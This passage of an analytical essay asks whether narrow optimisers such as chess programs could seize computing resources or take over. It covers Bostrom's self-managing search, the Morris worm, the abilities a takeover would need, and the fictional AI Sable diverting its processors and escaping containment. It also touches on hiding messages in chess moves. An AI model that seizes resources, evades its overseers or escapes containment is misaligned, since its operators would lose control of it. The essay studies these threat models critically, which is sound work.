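They also argue that evolving a new sensor in simulation is practically impossible, because a simulation contains only the influences its programmer thought to include. Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, likewise argues that simulated organisms can't evolve ways of interacting with their environment beyond those the designer provided. AlphaZero's practice games are a simulation of this kind, so on this point the research behind the radio supports the Utrecht objection.

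But the software around a program can have bugs, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases in which evolved programs exploited them. In one case, students in a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinitely large board. One evolved player encoded its moves in a way that let it request squares extremely far away. Opposing programs tried to enlarge their boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and lost the match.

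This player exhausted the memory of other programs just by naming squares. It resembles a chess program that interferes with other people's computers more closely than the radio does, although it gained no memory for itself. As with the radio, the effect was an accident of selection, and the discovery did not broaden the player's reach. AlphaZero has a fixed board and removes illegal moves, so it could not use this trick. Any similar flaw would have to be in the surrounding code, and training would find it only if exploiting it changed the recorded results of games.

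### A search that plans its own running

Bostrom describes a system that would leave its domain on purpose. A programmer gives it a formal test of success, and it searches for a solution that passes. If its methods are sophisticated enough, the system may first plan its search, deciding which areas to explore, what data to gather, and how to use the available computing resources. It would judge possible plans by their chance of finding a solution in the time allowed. A plan that began by acquiring more computers and removing people who might interrupt the search could rate highly by that measure.

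There are now two searches with different domains. The first looks for a solution to the problem, such as a good chess move. The second looks for a good way to run the first, so its domain includes computing power. A plan for solving a chess problem can therefore include how to use processors, even though the solution itself contains only chess moves.

Chess engines already manage their searches to some extent. Stockfish looks further along promising lines and cuts others short, while AlphaZero spreads its simulations unevenly across the possible moves. Both do this with hardware that somebody has assigned to them. One can imagine a gradual extension of this ability:

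| What the managing part can do | What it has to model |
|---|---|
| Divide a fixed number of simulations among moves | Chess positions |
| Decide how long to think about each move | Positions and the clock |
| Ask the operating system for more processors | Its own program as a job on a computer |
| Rent or break into other machines | Networks, owners, payment or security |

The first row describes AlphaZero. A program in any later row would need more options and a wider model, and more computing power wouldn't provide either. Bostrom doesn't explain how a program that started with only chess would get them. He writes that such "creative" plans come into view when the system's cognitive abilities are high enough, which assumes that the plans were already somewhere in its search space.

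If a system searches through computer programs, or through plans written in ordinary language, its options already include actions outside its intended domain, such as renting a server, along with an enormous number of useless ones. A more capable system can then find the idea of renting a server where a weaker one would miss it. Greater ability can't lead a system that searches only through chess moves to that idea, because it isn't among the options.

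Bostrom partly agrees with the Utrecht objection. He thought a program would probably need a world model about as rich as an adult human's even to conceive of a plan for taking over the world. He also thought that extra computing power could not realistically make up for the shortcomings of known algorithms, because the number of possible plans grows too fast. Both sides therefore deny that adding hardware to a simple search would produce a takeover. For Bostrom, the plan may be among those the program can search but too hard to find, whereas according to Responsible Intelligent Systems it is not among them at all. This difference matters in practice because better algorithms could overcome the first obstacle but not the second.

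A popular reply to Bostrom distinguishes tools from agents. The reading-group post *superintelligence 16 tool ais* quotes an argument from Holden Karnofsky's 2012 assessment of a research institute concerned with AI risk. Karnofsky said that a tool calculates which action would score best and displays the answer, while an agent calculates the same thing and carries it out. He counted the chess engine Rybka as a tool. The distinction helps if the danger lies in the answer, because a person can read a bad plan and reject it. It helps less with a self-managing search, which acquires extra computers while it is still working out the answer. A tool is safe from this only if the part that calculates cannot affect anything outside the hardware it already has.

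Bostrom's system would leave its domain by planning. Its options and its model would both include computers, so its reach would be wider than a chess engine's, but it could still be fairly narrow. A program that knew only about game moves and cloud-computing accounts might rent a server to improve its play. That would require much less than the human-like world model Bostrom says is needed to invent weapons and run propaganda campaigns, his examples of steps in a takeover plan.

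### A model wider than the task

A trained system might also contain more than its designers put in. In the discussion of *superintelligence 16 tool ais*, one commenter said that if he paused a conventional problem-solving program halfway through, he could predict its next steps exactly. He thought an agent could emerge only inside a search that people could not inspect this way, such as one using neural networks. Another pointed to research on "mesa-optimisation", in which training searches for a network and the one it finds is itself an optimiser, perhaps with a different objective from the one used in training.

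It is hard to see how AlphaZero could have learned a model of anything beyond chess. The network began with random weights and learned from 44 million games against itself. Training pushed v towards the actual results and p towards the moves that the search preferred, and slightly penalised large weights. None of this contains information about servers, electricity or people. The network may well have learned concepts that no human player has, but they would be about chess.

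A network that learned from human games would have some reason to represent the players as well as the pieces, because tired players and weak players make characteristic mistakes. One that learned from general text could know a great deal about computers before it played a game. How much of this knowledge would come from training on a single task is a separate question, but the possibility shows that we can't infer the breadth of a network's knowledge from the name of its task.

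A program can model much of the world and still have few ways to act on it. Drexler's translation system knows about chemistry and human motives, but it can only output text. A chess network limited to legal moves is far more confined. If it has 32 legal moves to choose from each turn, each move can carry five bits of information, so a game of 40 moves could carry 200 bits, or about 25 characters of plain text. Somebody would have to read the moves as a message, and the program would often have to play badly to spell it out.

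Such a network would model more than the board but could still only make chess moves. Its plans could affect things outside the game only through those moves, for example by leading a human opponent to do something, or through other outputs that somebody connected to it. For a chess engine trained only on its own games, this remains a conjecture with little support. It becomes a serious possibility when engineers give a narrow task to a system that already has a broad model of the world.

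### Does widening the search space beg the question?

Responsible Intelligent Systems anticipated the reply that a program's search space might include more than chess. It called this begging the question, since a program that can consider actions outside the game will of course find the strategies Omohundro described. The post compared this to teaching chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, and said we should not be surprised if the drone later kills its opponent.

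This criticism of Omohundro has some force. He presented his robot as a chess-playing machine, which suggests that even an ordinary chess program already poses the danger. But adding hardware to AlphaZero would not turn it into that robot, and anyone who argues from one to the other without mentioning the change has assumed what they needed to show.

But the objection has a similar weakness. If a "chess program" is by definition one whose search space contains only chess, then no chess program can do anything else, but we can't infer anything from this about the systems people will actually build to play chess. Those systems may be able to do other things for reasons unrelated to the game. Adapting a general system is often cheaper than building a special one, and engineers have since had language models play chess while letting them run commands on a computer.

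A program's domain can also widen without anyone intending it. Layzell didn't decide to include the laboratory's radio signals in his experiment, and the students in Texas presumably didn't think of their opponents' memory as part of the board. Whether a program's options have effects outside its official domain depends on its construction and surroundings, which people can investigate and get wrong.

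The drone example even supports part of Omohundro's case. The drone's only objective during the game is to win, and it kills without malice because that objective has been combined with abilities that came from somewhere else. Responsible Intelligent Systems assumes that the builders would see this coming. They probably would with a weapon, but they might not with an office assistant that has a company credit card and a chess problem to solve.

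According to the post, the search space of human intelligence probably can't be defined well, because it would be infinite in too many dimensions. But people pursue goals without a fixed list of possibilities, so a goal can have meaning without one, which limits how far the post's argument extends. The argument is sound for a system like AlphaZero, whose designers could list every move it would ever be able to make. If a program's outputs are commands to a networked computer, renting a server is already within its search space, and the remaining questions are whether the program is able to do it and whether its objective makes it worthwhile.

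## What abilities does taking over computing resources require?

A program needs almost no ability to get into thousands of other people's computers. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that copied itself across the Internet. The worm did not plan or learn, but by early the next morning it was running on thousands of machines, including some at NASA and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

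Nobody counted the computers the worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000, about a tenth of the computers then on the Internet. According to the US General Accounting Office's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), people at MIT had reportedly estimated that the worm infected 10% of their own machines, and somebody then applied that share to the whole network. But other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the Internet put the total at between 1,000 and 3,000. Even on the low estimate, a program with no model of what a computer is infected about 1,000 computers.

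The spread stopped because people changed the conditions the worm relied on. Many sites disconnected from the Internet, leaving only one or two computers online to exchange news and study the worm. Within about a day, researchers at Berkeley had posted repairs for the software flaws it used, and by Friday evening, two days after its release, most sites were rid of it. The defence was disorganised, as users didn't know whom to tell, nobody had a plan, and the sites that disconnected also cut themselves off from news of the repairs. It still worked because the worm could not respond to it.

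The worm also made no use of the computers it took over. It often infected the same machine several times, until the machine was too slow to do anything, and people noticed the slowdown. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have gone unnoticed for weeks, so the worm was stopped quickly partly because of Morris's choices and partly because it lacked intelligence. Still, a chess program that took over computers in this way would not play better chess.

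Living things have changed their surroundings with no more foresight than the worm had. Cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, give off oxygen as waste. Geologists date the first lasting rise of oxygen in the air to roughly 2.4 billion years ago. The oxygen altered the chemistry of the oceans and the land, and it probably poisoned many microbes that had evolved without it.

Unlike the worm's copies, the bacteria varied. When they met an obstacle, some of their descendants coped with it slightly better and left more offspring, so the population adapted by natural selection without any bacterium having to understand the obstacle. This takes many generations and failures. Replicators can change a planet this way if nothing there responds faster than they evolve, but the owner of a data centre can unplug its computers within hours.

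### Holding computers against their owners

To use ten thousand extra processors for a year when their owners want them back, a chess program would need several abilities that the worm lacked.

| Ability | What it involves for a chess program | The 1988 worm |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling itself and its hardware | Representing the fact that it runs on processors and would play better with more | None |
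| Finding resources | Locating machines that are fast enough and within reach | Tried whatever machines it could reach |
| Obtaining them by trade, persuasion or force | Paying for them, talking somebody into granting them, or breaking in | Force only |
| Adapting to countermeasures | Finding another way when the owners close one | None |
| Keeping them | Staying hidden or making itself too useful to remove, while the power and repairs continue | Lost most of them in two days |

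Obtaining machines may take the least ability, since a program with money can rent them. Renting isn't a takeover, but it would improve the program's chess as much as stealing the machines would. It would also give the owner a reason to keep them running, whereas theft would give the owner a reason to oppose the program.

A program that takes over computers has to model more of the world if their owners resist. An owner can repair the software, sue, ask the electricity company to shut off the power, or cut the wires. A program that models only computer networks can anticipate the software repair but not the other responses, so it may be able to break into computers but not keep control of them.

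One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a post from a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, imagined an AI that could only buy and sell shares, but did it so well that it acquired a large part of the world's assets. Another replied that governments would close the electronic markets before they tolerated such dominance, and anyone who wanted shares would have to go to a trading floor and sign a piece of paper. The AI could do nothing about this, because it couldn't sign paper. It might still do a lot of damage first, since closing the markets is expensive and people would put it off.

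### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom drew up his own list of abilities that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. He called them "cognitive superpowers", and *Superintelligence 8* summarises what each is for:

- *Intelligence amplification*: improving its own intelligence
- *Strategising*: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- *Social manipulation*: winning support and persuading people to let it out
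- *Hacking*: stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control
- *Technology research*: creating weapons, surveillance and space transport
- *Economic productivity*: earning money to spend on the takeover

Three of these abilities correspond to the ways of obtaining resources. A program could pay for them through economic productivity, persuade people to hand them over through social manipulation, or take them by hacking. Strategising covers much of what a program needs to adapt. Bostrom doesn't list self-modelling separately, presumably because an AI that can improve its own intelligence already models itself.

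He counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, which is much more than an agent would need to use some processors for a year. He thought a patient agent with no opponents could eventually spread through much of the reachable universe with roughly human intelligence, or with strong skills in just a few areas. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from opposition.

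Bostrom did not think that an AI would have to start with all six skills, because some can produce others. An AI that was very good at AI research, for example, might build itself the social skills it lacked. A specialist therefore doesn't always stay a specialist, but this depends on its speciality, since skill at chess doesn't produce any of the six.

In a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He wrote that a supercomputer might compare to a person as a person does to a mouse, but it might also compare as an elephant does to a mouse. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* added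 that people became powerful largely by storing knowledge and passing it on, which may be a fairly specific talent. If so, we can't infer an AI's power from its general intelligence, and inferring its intelligence from its power needs a separate argument.

### Armstrong's model of specialists and generalists

If holding computers takes several abilities, a program that is superb at one and poor at the others might seem harmless. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) that it could be the most dangerous kind. He imagined scoring an AI from 0 to 100 on three abilities and multiplying the scores to get its power:

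P = social × spatial × scientific

Each combination of scores also takes a certain amount of effort to build. Armstrong asked what would happen if three designs took the same effort: a generalist scoring 10 on everything, a design with two moderate strengths, and an extreme specialist.

| Design | Scores | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 |
| Two moderate strengths | (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 |
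| Social specialist | (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 |
| Social and spatial specialists, badly joined | (21, 21, 5) | 2,205 |

On these numbers, anyone who wants power should build the specialist. Armstrong supposed that a social specialist and a spatial specialist would interfere with each other if combined and perform at only (21, 21, 5), which makes the pair weaker than either alone. If each kept its full strength, the pair would score (100, 100, 5) and have a power of 50,000.

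Multiplying the scores favours generalists, because a product of numbers with a fixed total is largest when the numbers are equal. The specialist's scores add up to 110, and the same 110 points spread evenly would give a power of about 49,000. The specialist is more powerful only because Armstrong assumes that the effort needed to give a generalist 30 points would give a specialist 110. He suggested this might happen because social ability is easy to build but delicate, so that adding spatial ability disrupts it, or because an AI can improve itself more easily within a narrow domain.

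Armstrong cited the history of AI as evidence that broad ability is hard to achieve. Programs had won at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without general intelligence, while attempts to build general intelligence had repeatedly disappointed. That was a fair summary in 2014, but general-purpose language models have since improved at many tasks together, which makes it harder to believe that breadth is as hard to achieve as his numbers imply.

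The result also depends on the specialist's low scores. If they fall from 5 to 4, its power drops to 1,600 and the design with two moderate strengths beats it. At 3, its power is 900 and even the generalist is stronger. At zero, it has no power however good it is at its speciality, and an ordinary chess engine falls into this category. Armstrong allowed for this in his conclusion, writing that the most dangerous AI might combine an overwhelming advantage in one area with a bare minimum of general intelligence.

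How badly specialists fit together matters just as much. If the pair performed at (23, 23, 5) instead of (21, 21, 5), its power would be 2,645 and it would beat the single specialist, though it would presumably take about twice the effort. A commenter on the post pointed out that mathematicians already know a very good way to combine experts' predictions. The reply was that this works when all the experts are predicting the same thing. For example, somebody planning an expedition like Columbus's has to divide their time between charming royalty and inspecting the ships, and an expert on only one of these can't determine the right split.

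### Wei Dai's replies

Armstrong took the idea of multiplying the scores from a comment by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI risk. Dai had asked why evolution hasn't filled every niche with specialised minds. People took up chemical engineering and programming long before evolution could have produced a species specialised for either. This is hard to explain if building a general intelligence and letting it specialise is a poor way to develop a skill. Dai's explanation was that creatures with a serious weakness in one ability lose to more rounded ones.

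Armstrong didn't think evolution was very informative about which abilities a takeover requires. He argued that most animal intelligence is extremely specialised, and that humans are general only by their own standards, since they would do badly at predicting a randomly chosen computer program. He thought human success showed that a minimum of understanding and planning can achieve a lot, especially when each generation can build on the last. Dai replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict random programs, so it was strange to count this failure against humans.

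Dai's argument seems stronger, at least for takeovers. To keep ten thousand processors, a program has to cope with owners and engineers rather than randomly chosen programs. Another commenter gave a further reason to expect generalists to do better against opposition: a narrow intelligence can try only one approach, which has to work, while a general one can search through many. Like the worm, a specialist with only one method fails once the owners block that method.

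Dai's other reply makes specialists look more dangerous. A purely narrow AI, without even minimal general intelligence, becomes Armstrong's dangerous specialist as soon as a person works with it. In the model, a program scoring (100, 0, 0) has no power, but a partner who supplies a 5 for each missing ability raises the pair's power to 2,500. Dai concluded that such tool AIs are not safe.

The reply shows that narrow programs can contribute to a takeover, but the person would be choosing the aim. People already rent large numbers of processors to run chess engines. The engines get more hardware, but their owners do everything on the list of abilities, from finding the machines to paying the bill. Nobody would say that the engine had acquired the processors, and the same would be true if a thief stole them to run it.

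### Gans on a specialist that its maker cannot control

A program that lacked the abilities for a takeover might build another program that had them. The economist Joshua Gans argued that it might have good reason not to. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a model of a "jungle" economy, in which agents differ in strength and any agent can take everything that a weaker one owns. People's strengths, s, run from 0 to 1, and f(s) is the amount that people of strength s own. A paperclip-making AI starts with no strength and can spend resources to gain some. If it builds up to strength y, at a cost c(y), the resources left for paperclips are

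(everything owned by people weaker than y) − c(y)

The AI takes over completely if each increase in strength lets it seize more resources than the increase uses up. Suppose human strength ranges from 0 to 1, people at every strength own the same amount, and their resources total 1. An AI of strength y can then seize y. Let c(y) be the resources it uses to reach that strength. If c(y) = y²/4, the AI does best to seize everything, and has 0.75 left. If c(y) = y², it does best to stop at y = 0.5, where it seizes 0.5 and uses 0.25. It leaves the stronger half of humanity alone because gaining the strength to beat them would use up more than they own. A limited takeover can therefore leave an AI with more resources than a total one, even if it cares only about paperclips.

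So far the AI has bought its power. Gans adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with goals of their own, and gaining power requires one that specialises in gaining power. If the paperclip maker switches on such a specialist, the specialist will be stronger than the paperclip maker and will want resources for accumulating more power. It will take everybody's resources, including the paperclip maker's, and no paperclips will be made. The paperclip maker foresees this and leaves the specialist off. It faces the same problem that people face in controlling a stronger AI, and the harder that problem is, the stronger its reason for restraint.

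Research specialists in the model, by contrast, cannot seize anything, so the paperclip maker can employ them and withhold resources from them. Gans concluded that AIs of this kind would stay weak and get what they need through voluntary trade.

Gans argues that even if a superintelligent machine gave its specialist a better goal, such as collecting resources and handing them over, the specialist would keep accumulating them instead of switching itself off. It could never be certain its job was finished, because it would put some probability on being needed again or on needing more power.

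The argument depends on the specialist being an agent with its own aims. But much of what a chess program would need to seize computers could come from ordinary tools, which have no aims. A worm, for example, would not pursue its own goals against the program that released it, though it might clog the machines so badly that the program couldn't use them. Gans acknowledges that a takeover is also possible if an AI can improve its own abilities while keeping its original goal, because it then never has to hand power to another agent. He says his paper cannot settle whether an AI could do this.

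Gans's model also assumes that betrayal is certain. Suppose instead that the paperclip maker has some chance of keeping control of the specialist. If it makes 100 paperclips a day alone, and would make 10,000 with an obedient specialist and none with a disobedient one, switching the specialist on is worthwhile at anything above a 1% chance of control. A chess program that aims for a high average score would need a much higher chance. In the Elo example, a program level with its opponents would need 85%, the same as for seizing the computers itself. The restraint Gans predicts is therefore more believable for programs with little to gain than for the maximisers he set out to discuss.

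### Limits on any single planner

Some sceptics accept that AI systems will be much better than people at many tasks but doubt that one of them could outmanoeuvre everybody else. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman distinguish short-term goals, such as winning a chess game or writing software to order, from long-term ones, such as setting a company's strategy for the next decade. People can judge short-term work once it is finished and train AI systems on those judgements. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to be more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

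One argument is that intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans get longer, because the world is chaotic. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but over a long enough period neither does better than the seasonal average. Other evidence offered for this comes from the Swedish army's entrance examinations, where men who went into fields such as engineering, law and medicine had scored higher than men who became chief executives or politicians, even though the chief executives and politicians had to plan further ahead.

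One critic pointed out that the Swedish figures don't show that intelligence is of little use to leaders. If boards and voters also select for charisma or ambition, the average intelligence score of those they choose will fall, even if a higher score would help each of them. The argument from chaos is better, though it doesn't show that human planners are already close to the limit.

Barak and Edelman also think that an AI with long-term plans of its own should be compared with people who have short-term AI systems to help them, not with people alone, as it usually is. Those systems would include some that find flaws in software and some that prove programs are secure. With such help, computer owners in 1988 could have fixed the flaws before the worm arrived.

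Barak and Edelman's distinction between short and long plans is less reassuring about a takeover of computing resources than about a takeover of the world. They count hacking as an engineering skill, and they expect AI to excel at engineering. Another critic argued that an AI with no advantage at long plans would make short ones, such as getting into as many computers as possible. On Barak and Edelman's view, the AI would find it harder to keep the computers for years while the owners and their own AI systems worked to get them back.

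They were also sceptical about persuasion, remarking that superior intelligence is little help in getting a bone away from a dog. A commenter made the good point that a person is much better at this than another dog is, because a person can trade the dog something it prefers.

In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that AI is limited by knowledge rather than foresight, and that chess has misled people about this. A chess program sees the whole board and knows exactly what each move will do, so it can always improve with more computing power. For most other work, such as designing a rocket or running a company, an AI also needs knowledge, and knowledge of one subject can't replace knowledge of another. Much of this knowledge is held in private databases and by people across the economy. Lee compares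 believers in an all-powerful AI to the socialist planners whom the economist Friedrich Hayek criticised in 1945. The planners thought of the economy as a chessboard, but the local facts they needed were scattered among millions of people.

New knowledge also takes trial and error. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for a light-bulb filament, and Lee expects an AI with a plan for microscopic factories to need years of experiments, costly machinery and a lot of human help. People won't give that help unless they understand what it is for. When Lee raised this in an interview, Bostrom replied that a cleverer designer could choose a design that tolerates uncertainty, as Lego bricks click into place without anybody measuring them. That could cut the number of experiments, but it is hard to know by how much.

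A commenter on the article disputed the contrast with chess, arguing that the real world also follows rules, the laws of physics. This misses much of Lee's point, since nobody can work out what is in a company's private files just by knowing those laws. The commenter's stronger example was StarCraft, a strategy game in which players can't see most of what their opponents are doing. AI systems learned to play it better than almost all humans. Hidden information alone doesn't stop a program that can practise millions of times, but nobody can practise taking over the world's data centres that way.

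Computers are again an easier target than the rest of the world. An AI can test most software without a laboratory or an assistant, and it can learn much about how data centres work from public documents. Lee's argument becomes much stronger if the AI needs more hardware than already exists. Minsky's chess machine, which would turn the universe into computers, would first have to make chips. Firms hold the knowledge needed to do that, and their employees would have to cooperate or lose control of it.

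### Relentless, creative resourcefulness

In late 2025 Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, proposed a different answer to what a takeover requires. *“Intelligence” → “Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness”* (2025) suggests that people who worry about superintelligence taking over should drop the disputed word "intelligence" and name the ability they have in mind. Raemon defines its three parts:

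- *Relentlessness* is the ability to keep making new attempts after failures.
- *Resourcefulness* is the ability to seek out many possible resources and use them in unusual ways in unfamiliar situations.
- *Creativity* is the ability to see a situation in an entirely new way, which can suggest whole classes of approach.

The phrase adapts the investor Paul Graham's advice that start-up founders should be "relentlessly resourceful". Graham's reason is that the difficulties in any interesting field are new, so persistence alone won't overcome them, and this applies to takeovers too. The Morris worm persisted mechanically, but it stopped spreading because it had no other methods.

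The most resourceful way for a program to get more processors may be to ask the person who runs the machines. Raemon gives a similar example from a cinema where the film was far too loud. He first tried to work out how to make every cinema quieter, which would mean finding out who sets the volume at a large chain and changing their incentives. Then he thought to ask at the front desk, and the staff lowered the volume.

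Raemon's more important claim is that difficult intellectual work doesn't always need this ability. He thought the language models of 2025 were bad at it and succeeded by knowing a great deal and spotting useful connections. If that is right, people might get a lot of valuable work from AI systems without giving them the ability that makes a takeover likely. Other readers disagreed about which part of the ability the models lacked. Several thought the models were already creative enough and that relentlessness was easy to add, since a simple outer program can tell a model to keep trying. They thought the models lacked discernment, the judgement to tell which of many attempts deserves more work.

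Taking over computing resources also requires the discernment to avoid hopeless attempts, because a million clumsy attempts to get into a data centre will alert its staff. In a chess search, by contrast, a program that tries a million hopeless lines loses only time.

Raemon also discusses Sable, a fictional AI from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable's makers give it 200,000 processors for sixteen hours to work on unsolved mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Its promising ideas occupy fewer than 13,000 of the processors, and it uses the rest to work on becoming more capable. Its makers have trained it both to keep looking for new approaches and to stay inside its container. But the habit of looking for new approaches is more general, and after trying enough new ways of thinking, Sable finds some that the restrictions don't cover.

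The story updates Minsky's machine, which takes over the Earth to prove a theorem, by filling in the missing abilities. Because it is fiction, it is not evidence that a real system would behave this way. But unlike Minsky's version, it explains where the abilities came from. Sable was already resourceful before it worked on the Riemann hypothesis, because its makers had trained it on every kind of long task they could devise.

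## Can training on one objective produce broad ability?

Sable's makers gave it broad abilities by training it on many kinds of task. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), four DeepMind researchers argued that one task could be enough if the surrounding world was varied. They were Satinder Singh, Doina Precup, Richard Sutton and David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaZero. Their hypothesis is that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise an agent's reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) quote this hypothesis and dispute it in *Scalar reward is not enough*.

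If they are right, a program trained on one narrow goal could become broadly competent without anybody adding abilities by hand. Omohundro needed something like this to get from an ordinary chess program to his chess robot.

### The squirrel, the robot and the pebbles

A squirrel that only wants to minimise its hunger needs senses and paws to find nuts, planning and memory to live through the winter on the nuts it has buried, and social skill to stop other animals from stealing them. TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021) retells this example from the paper. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness needs even more abilities, because it has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, handle them, remember where they are, follow conversation well enough to foresee the next mess, and encourage young children to make less of it.

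The example in *Reward Is Enough* closest to the chess program is an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might study how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, quarry stone and shape new pebbles, or build a pebble-collecting company. The paper presents this as a hopeful prospect, but Vamplew and colleagues found it strikingly similar to the paperclip maximiser.

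In all three examples, the environment is supposed to make the ability necessary. Children make messes in kitchens, so a robot that keeps a kitchen as clean as possible must deal with children. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replied that a robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the children. He concluded that people must impose constraints from outside. His example also weakens the argument about abilities, because a reward doesn't require an ability if a cruder method earns the same score, and a robot that killed the children would need less language and tact than a helpful one.

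### Useful abilities and learned abilities

According to *Reward Is Enough*, an agent that can continually adjust its behaviour to get more reward must eventually develop any ability its environment repeatedly requires. This depends heavily on whether the agent can keep making those adjustments, because an agent that learns by trial and error can only reinforce behaviour it has already happened to try.

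Suppose talking a child out of painting the fridge takes ten steps, with ten options at each, and the robot gets a reward only if it chooses correctly every time. Random attempts would succeed about once in ten billion tries, which would take more than 300 years at one try per second. If each correct step earned a small reward, the robot could learn the steps one at a time, in at most about a hundred tries. The ability is equally useful in both cases, but the robot is likely to learn it only when each step is rewarded.

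A young squirrel that buries no nuts may starve in its first winter, before it can learn from the mistake. Natural selection did much of the learning over many generations, and each squirrel inherits the result. An engineer with one robot can't rely on earlier generations to have done that learning.

Sutton accepted the distinction between posing a problem and solving it. In *What is AI?*, a 2021 AIhub interview by Stephen Hanson, he said reward was "enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". *Reward is enough* also gives no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. The data scientist Herbert Roitblat told TechTalks that trial and error might be enough if time were unlimited, just as monkeys at typewriters might eventually type any given text.

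As Sutton reads it, the hypothesis implies that a chess program would benefit from hacking if its world contained computers it could hack, but not that training would teach it to hack.

### What the environment contributes

When AlphaZero trained on chess, it maximised a single reward and learned only chess, because its environment contained nothing else. The pebble collector's reward is just as simple, but its environment contains tides, tools and people. *What's Next if Reward is Enough?* (2023) states that simple rewards can lead to general intelligence provided the environment is complex enough.

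Roitblat objected that somebody has to specify the possible actions and the reward before reinforcement learning can start. He thought that supplying them was the real problem of general intelligence, and that the hypothesis therefore left out what most needs explaining. The kitchen robot, for example, can't learn to talk to children unless somebody has given it a microphone and a loudspeaker. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague as to be almost meaningless. This is too harsh, because the hypothesis does make the definite claim that engineers don't need separate objectives for language, memory and planning.

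Vamplew and colleagues object to the single number. *Reward Is Enough* had already answered that one number can represent several aims by giving each a weight. But a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose a kitchen robot has three routines, each scored out of ten for cleanliness and for quiet:

| Routine | Cleanliness | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Scrub all day | 10 | 0 |
| Clean at mealtimes | 4 | 4 |
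| Do nothing | 0 | 10 |

If cleanliness has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, the routines score 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). At least one of the two extremes always scores 5 or more, so the robot never chooses to clean at mealtimes, even if the family would like that best. It would choose to if the reward were instead the lower of the cleanliness and quiet scores. The example is a good argument against weighted sums, but it doesn't show that a single-number reward can't work.

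Vamplew and colleagues' argument about changing goals is better. An agent that has only ever observed one number has no basis for adapting when that number starts to measure something else, whereas an agent that tracks cleanliness and quiet separately can adjust almost immediately. This would matter a great deal for a household robot, but much less for a narrow optimiser, whose objective stays the same. They also agree that a single reward is enough for an agent to acquire knowledge and learn to imitate others.

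### Evolution as a single-objective process

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it has produced human intelligence. TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* (2021) takes this as proof that the hypothesis is scientifically valid, but warns that a pure reward approach would have "very hefty requirements" in practice.

But selection for reproductive success also produced tapeworms, which have no gut. Their ancestors had one, but an animal that absorbs food its host has already digested does better without it. Most other species are specialists too, and only one of the millions alive today writes software. Tapeworms evolved on the same varied planet as people, but each tapeworm encounters only a small part of it. The variety that matters for learning is in the problems the learner encounters.

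Humans are better evidence for the hypothesis, but they don't have evolution's objective. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals pursue food, water, company and sex, and need not represent reproduction as a goal. If training a chess program in a rich world worked like evolution, it might produce a system with broad abilities that no longer cared only about chess. Such a system wouldn't be narrow in goal or competence, and the argument that it would seize computers to win more games would no longer apply. Turner's claim that reward need not become a trained system's goal supports this possibility.

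Human abilities also extend far beyond the tasks that evolution selected for, as Dai's example of programming shows. One commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggested that the closest thing to a module for general intelligence might be a module for acquiring skills, which would produce specialised modules for particular domains. If that is right, evolution only had to produce an ability to learn skills, rather than select for each one separately.

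### Training on each task, or generalising from others

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made a related distinction between task-based and generalisation-based approaches to AI. In the task-based approach, developers train a system on each task they want it to perform, as DeepMind trained separate networks for chess and shogi. Ngo compared this to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere but needs a different device for each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can do new tasks with little or no training on them because it has learned something relevant from other tasks.

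Some jobs are hard to learn by the task-based approach. Ngo's example was running a company, where it takes years to find out whether a decision was good. Taking over data centres is similar because a program can't practise it millions of times, so it would have to get most of the necessary skills elsewhere. Training on a single objective could therefore lead to a takeover only if that training taught skills that carry over to very different tasks.

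### Predicting the next word

Language models are the best evidence that this can happen. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in a text (or, more exactly, the next *token*, which may be only part of a word). The network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its error, or *loss*, is

loss = −log(probability it gave to the word that actually came next)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over an enormous amount of text, an objective as simple as the result of a chess game.

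Many kinds of knowledge help a model predict text. Knowing geography helps it finish a sentence about Peru, knowing both languages helps it finish a translation, and tracking the pieces helps it continue the record of a chess game. Silver and Sutton (2025) write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that language models have reached "a sweeping level of generality" by training on human data. If developers trained the same network with the same objective on only chess records, it would learn about chess and perhaps a little about chess players. The difference in breadth would come entirely from the data.

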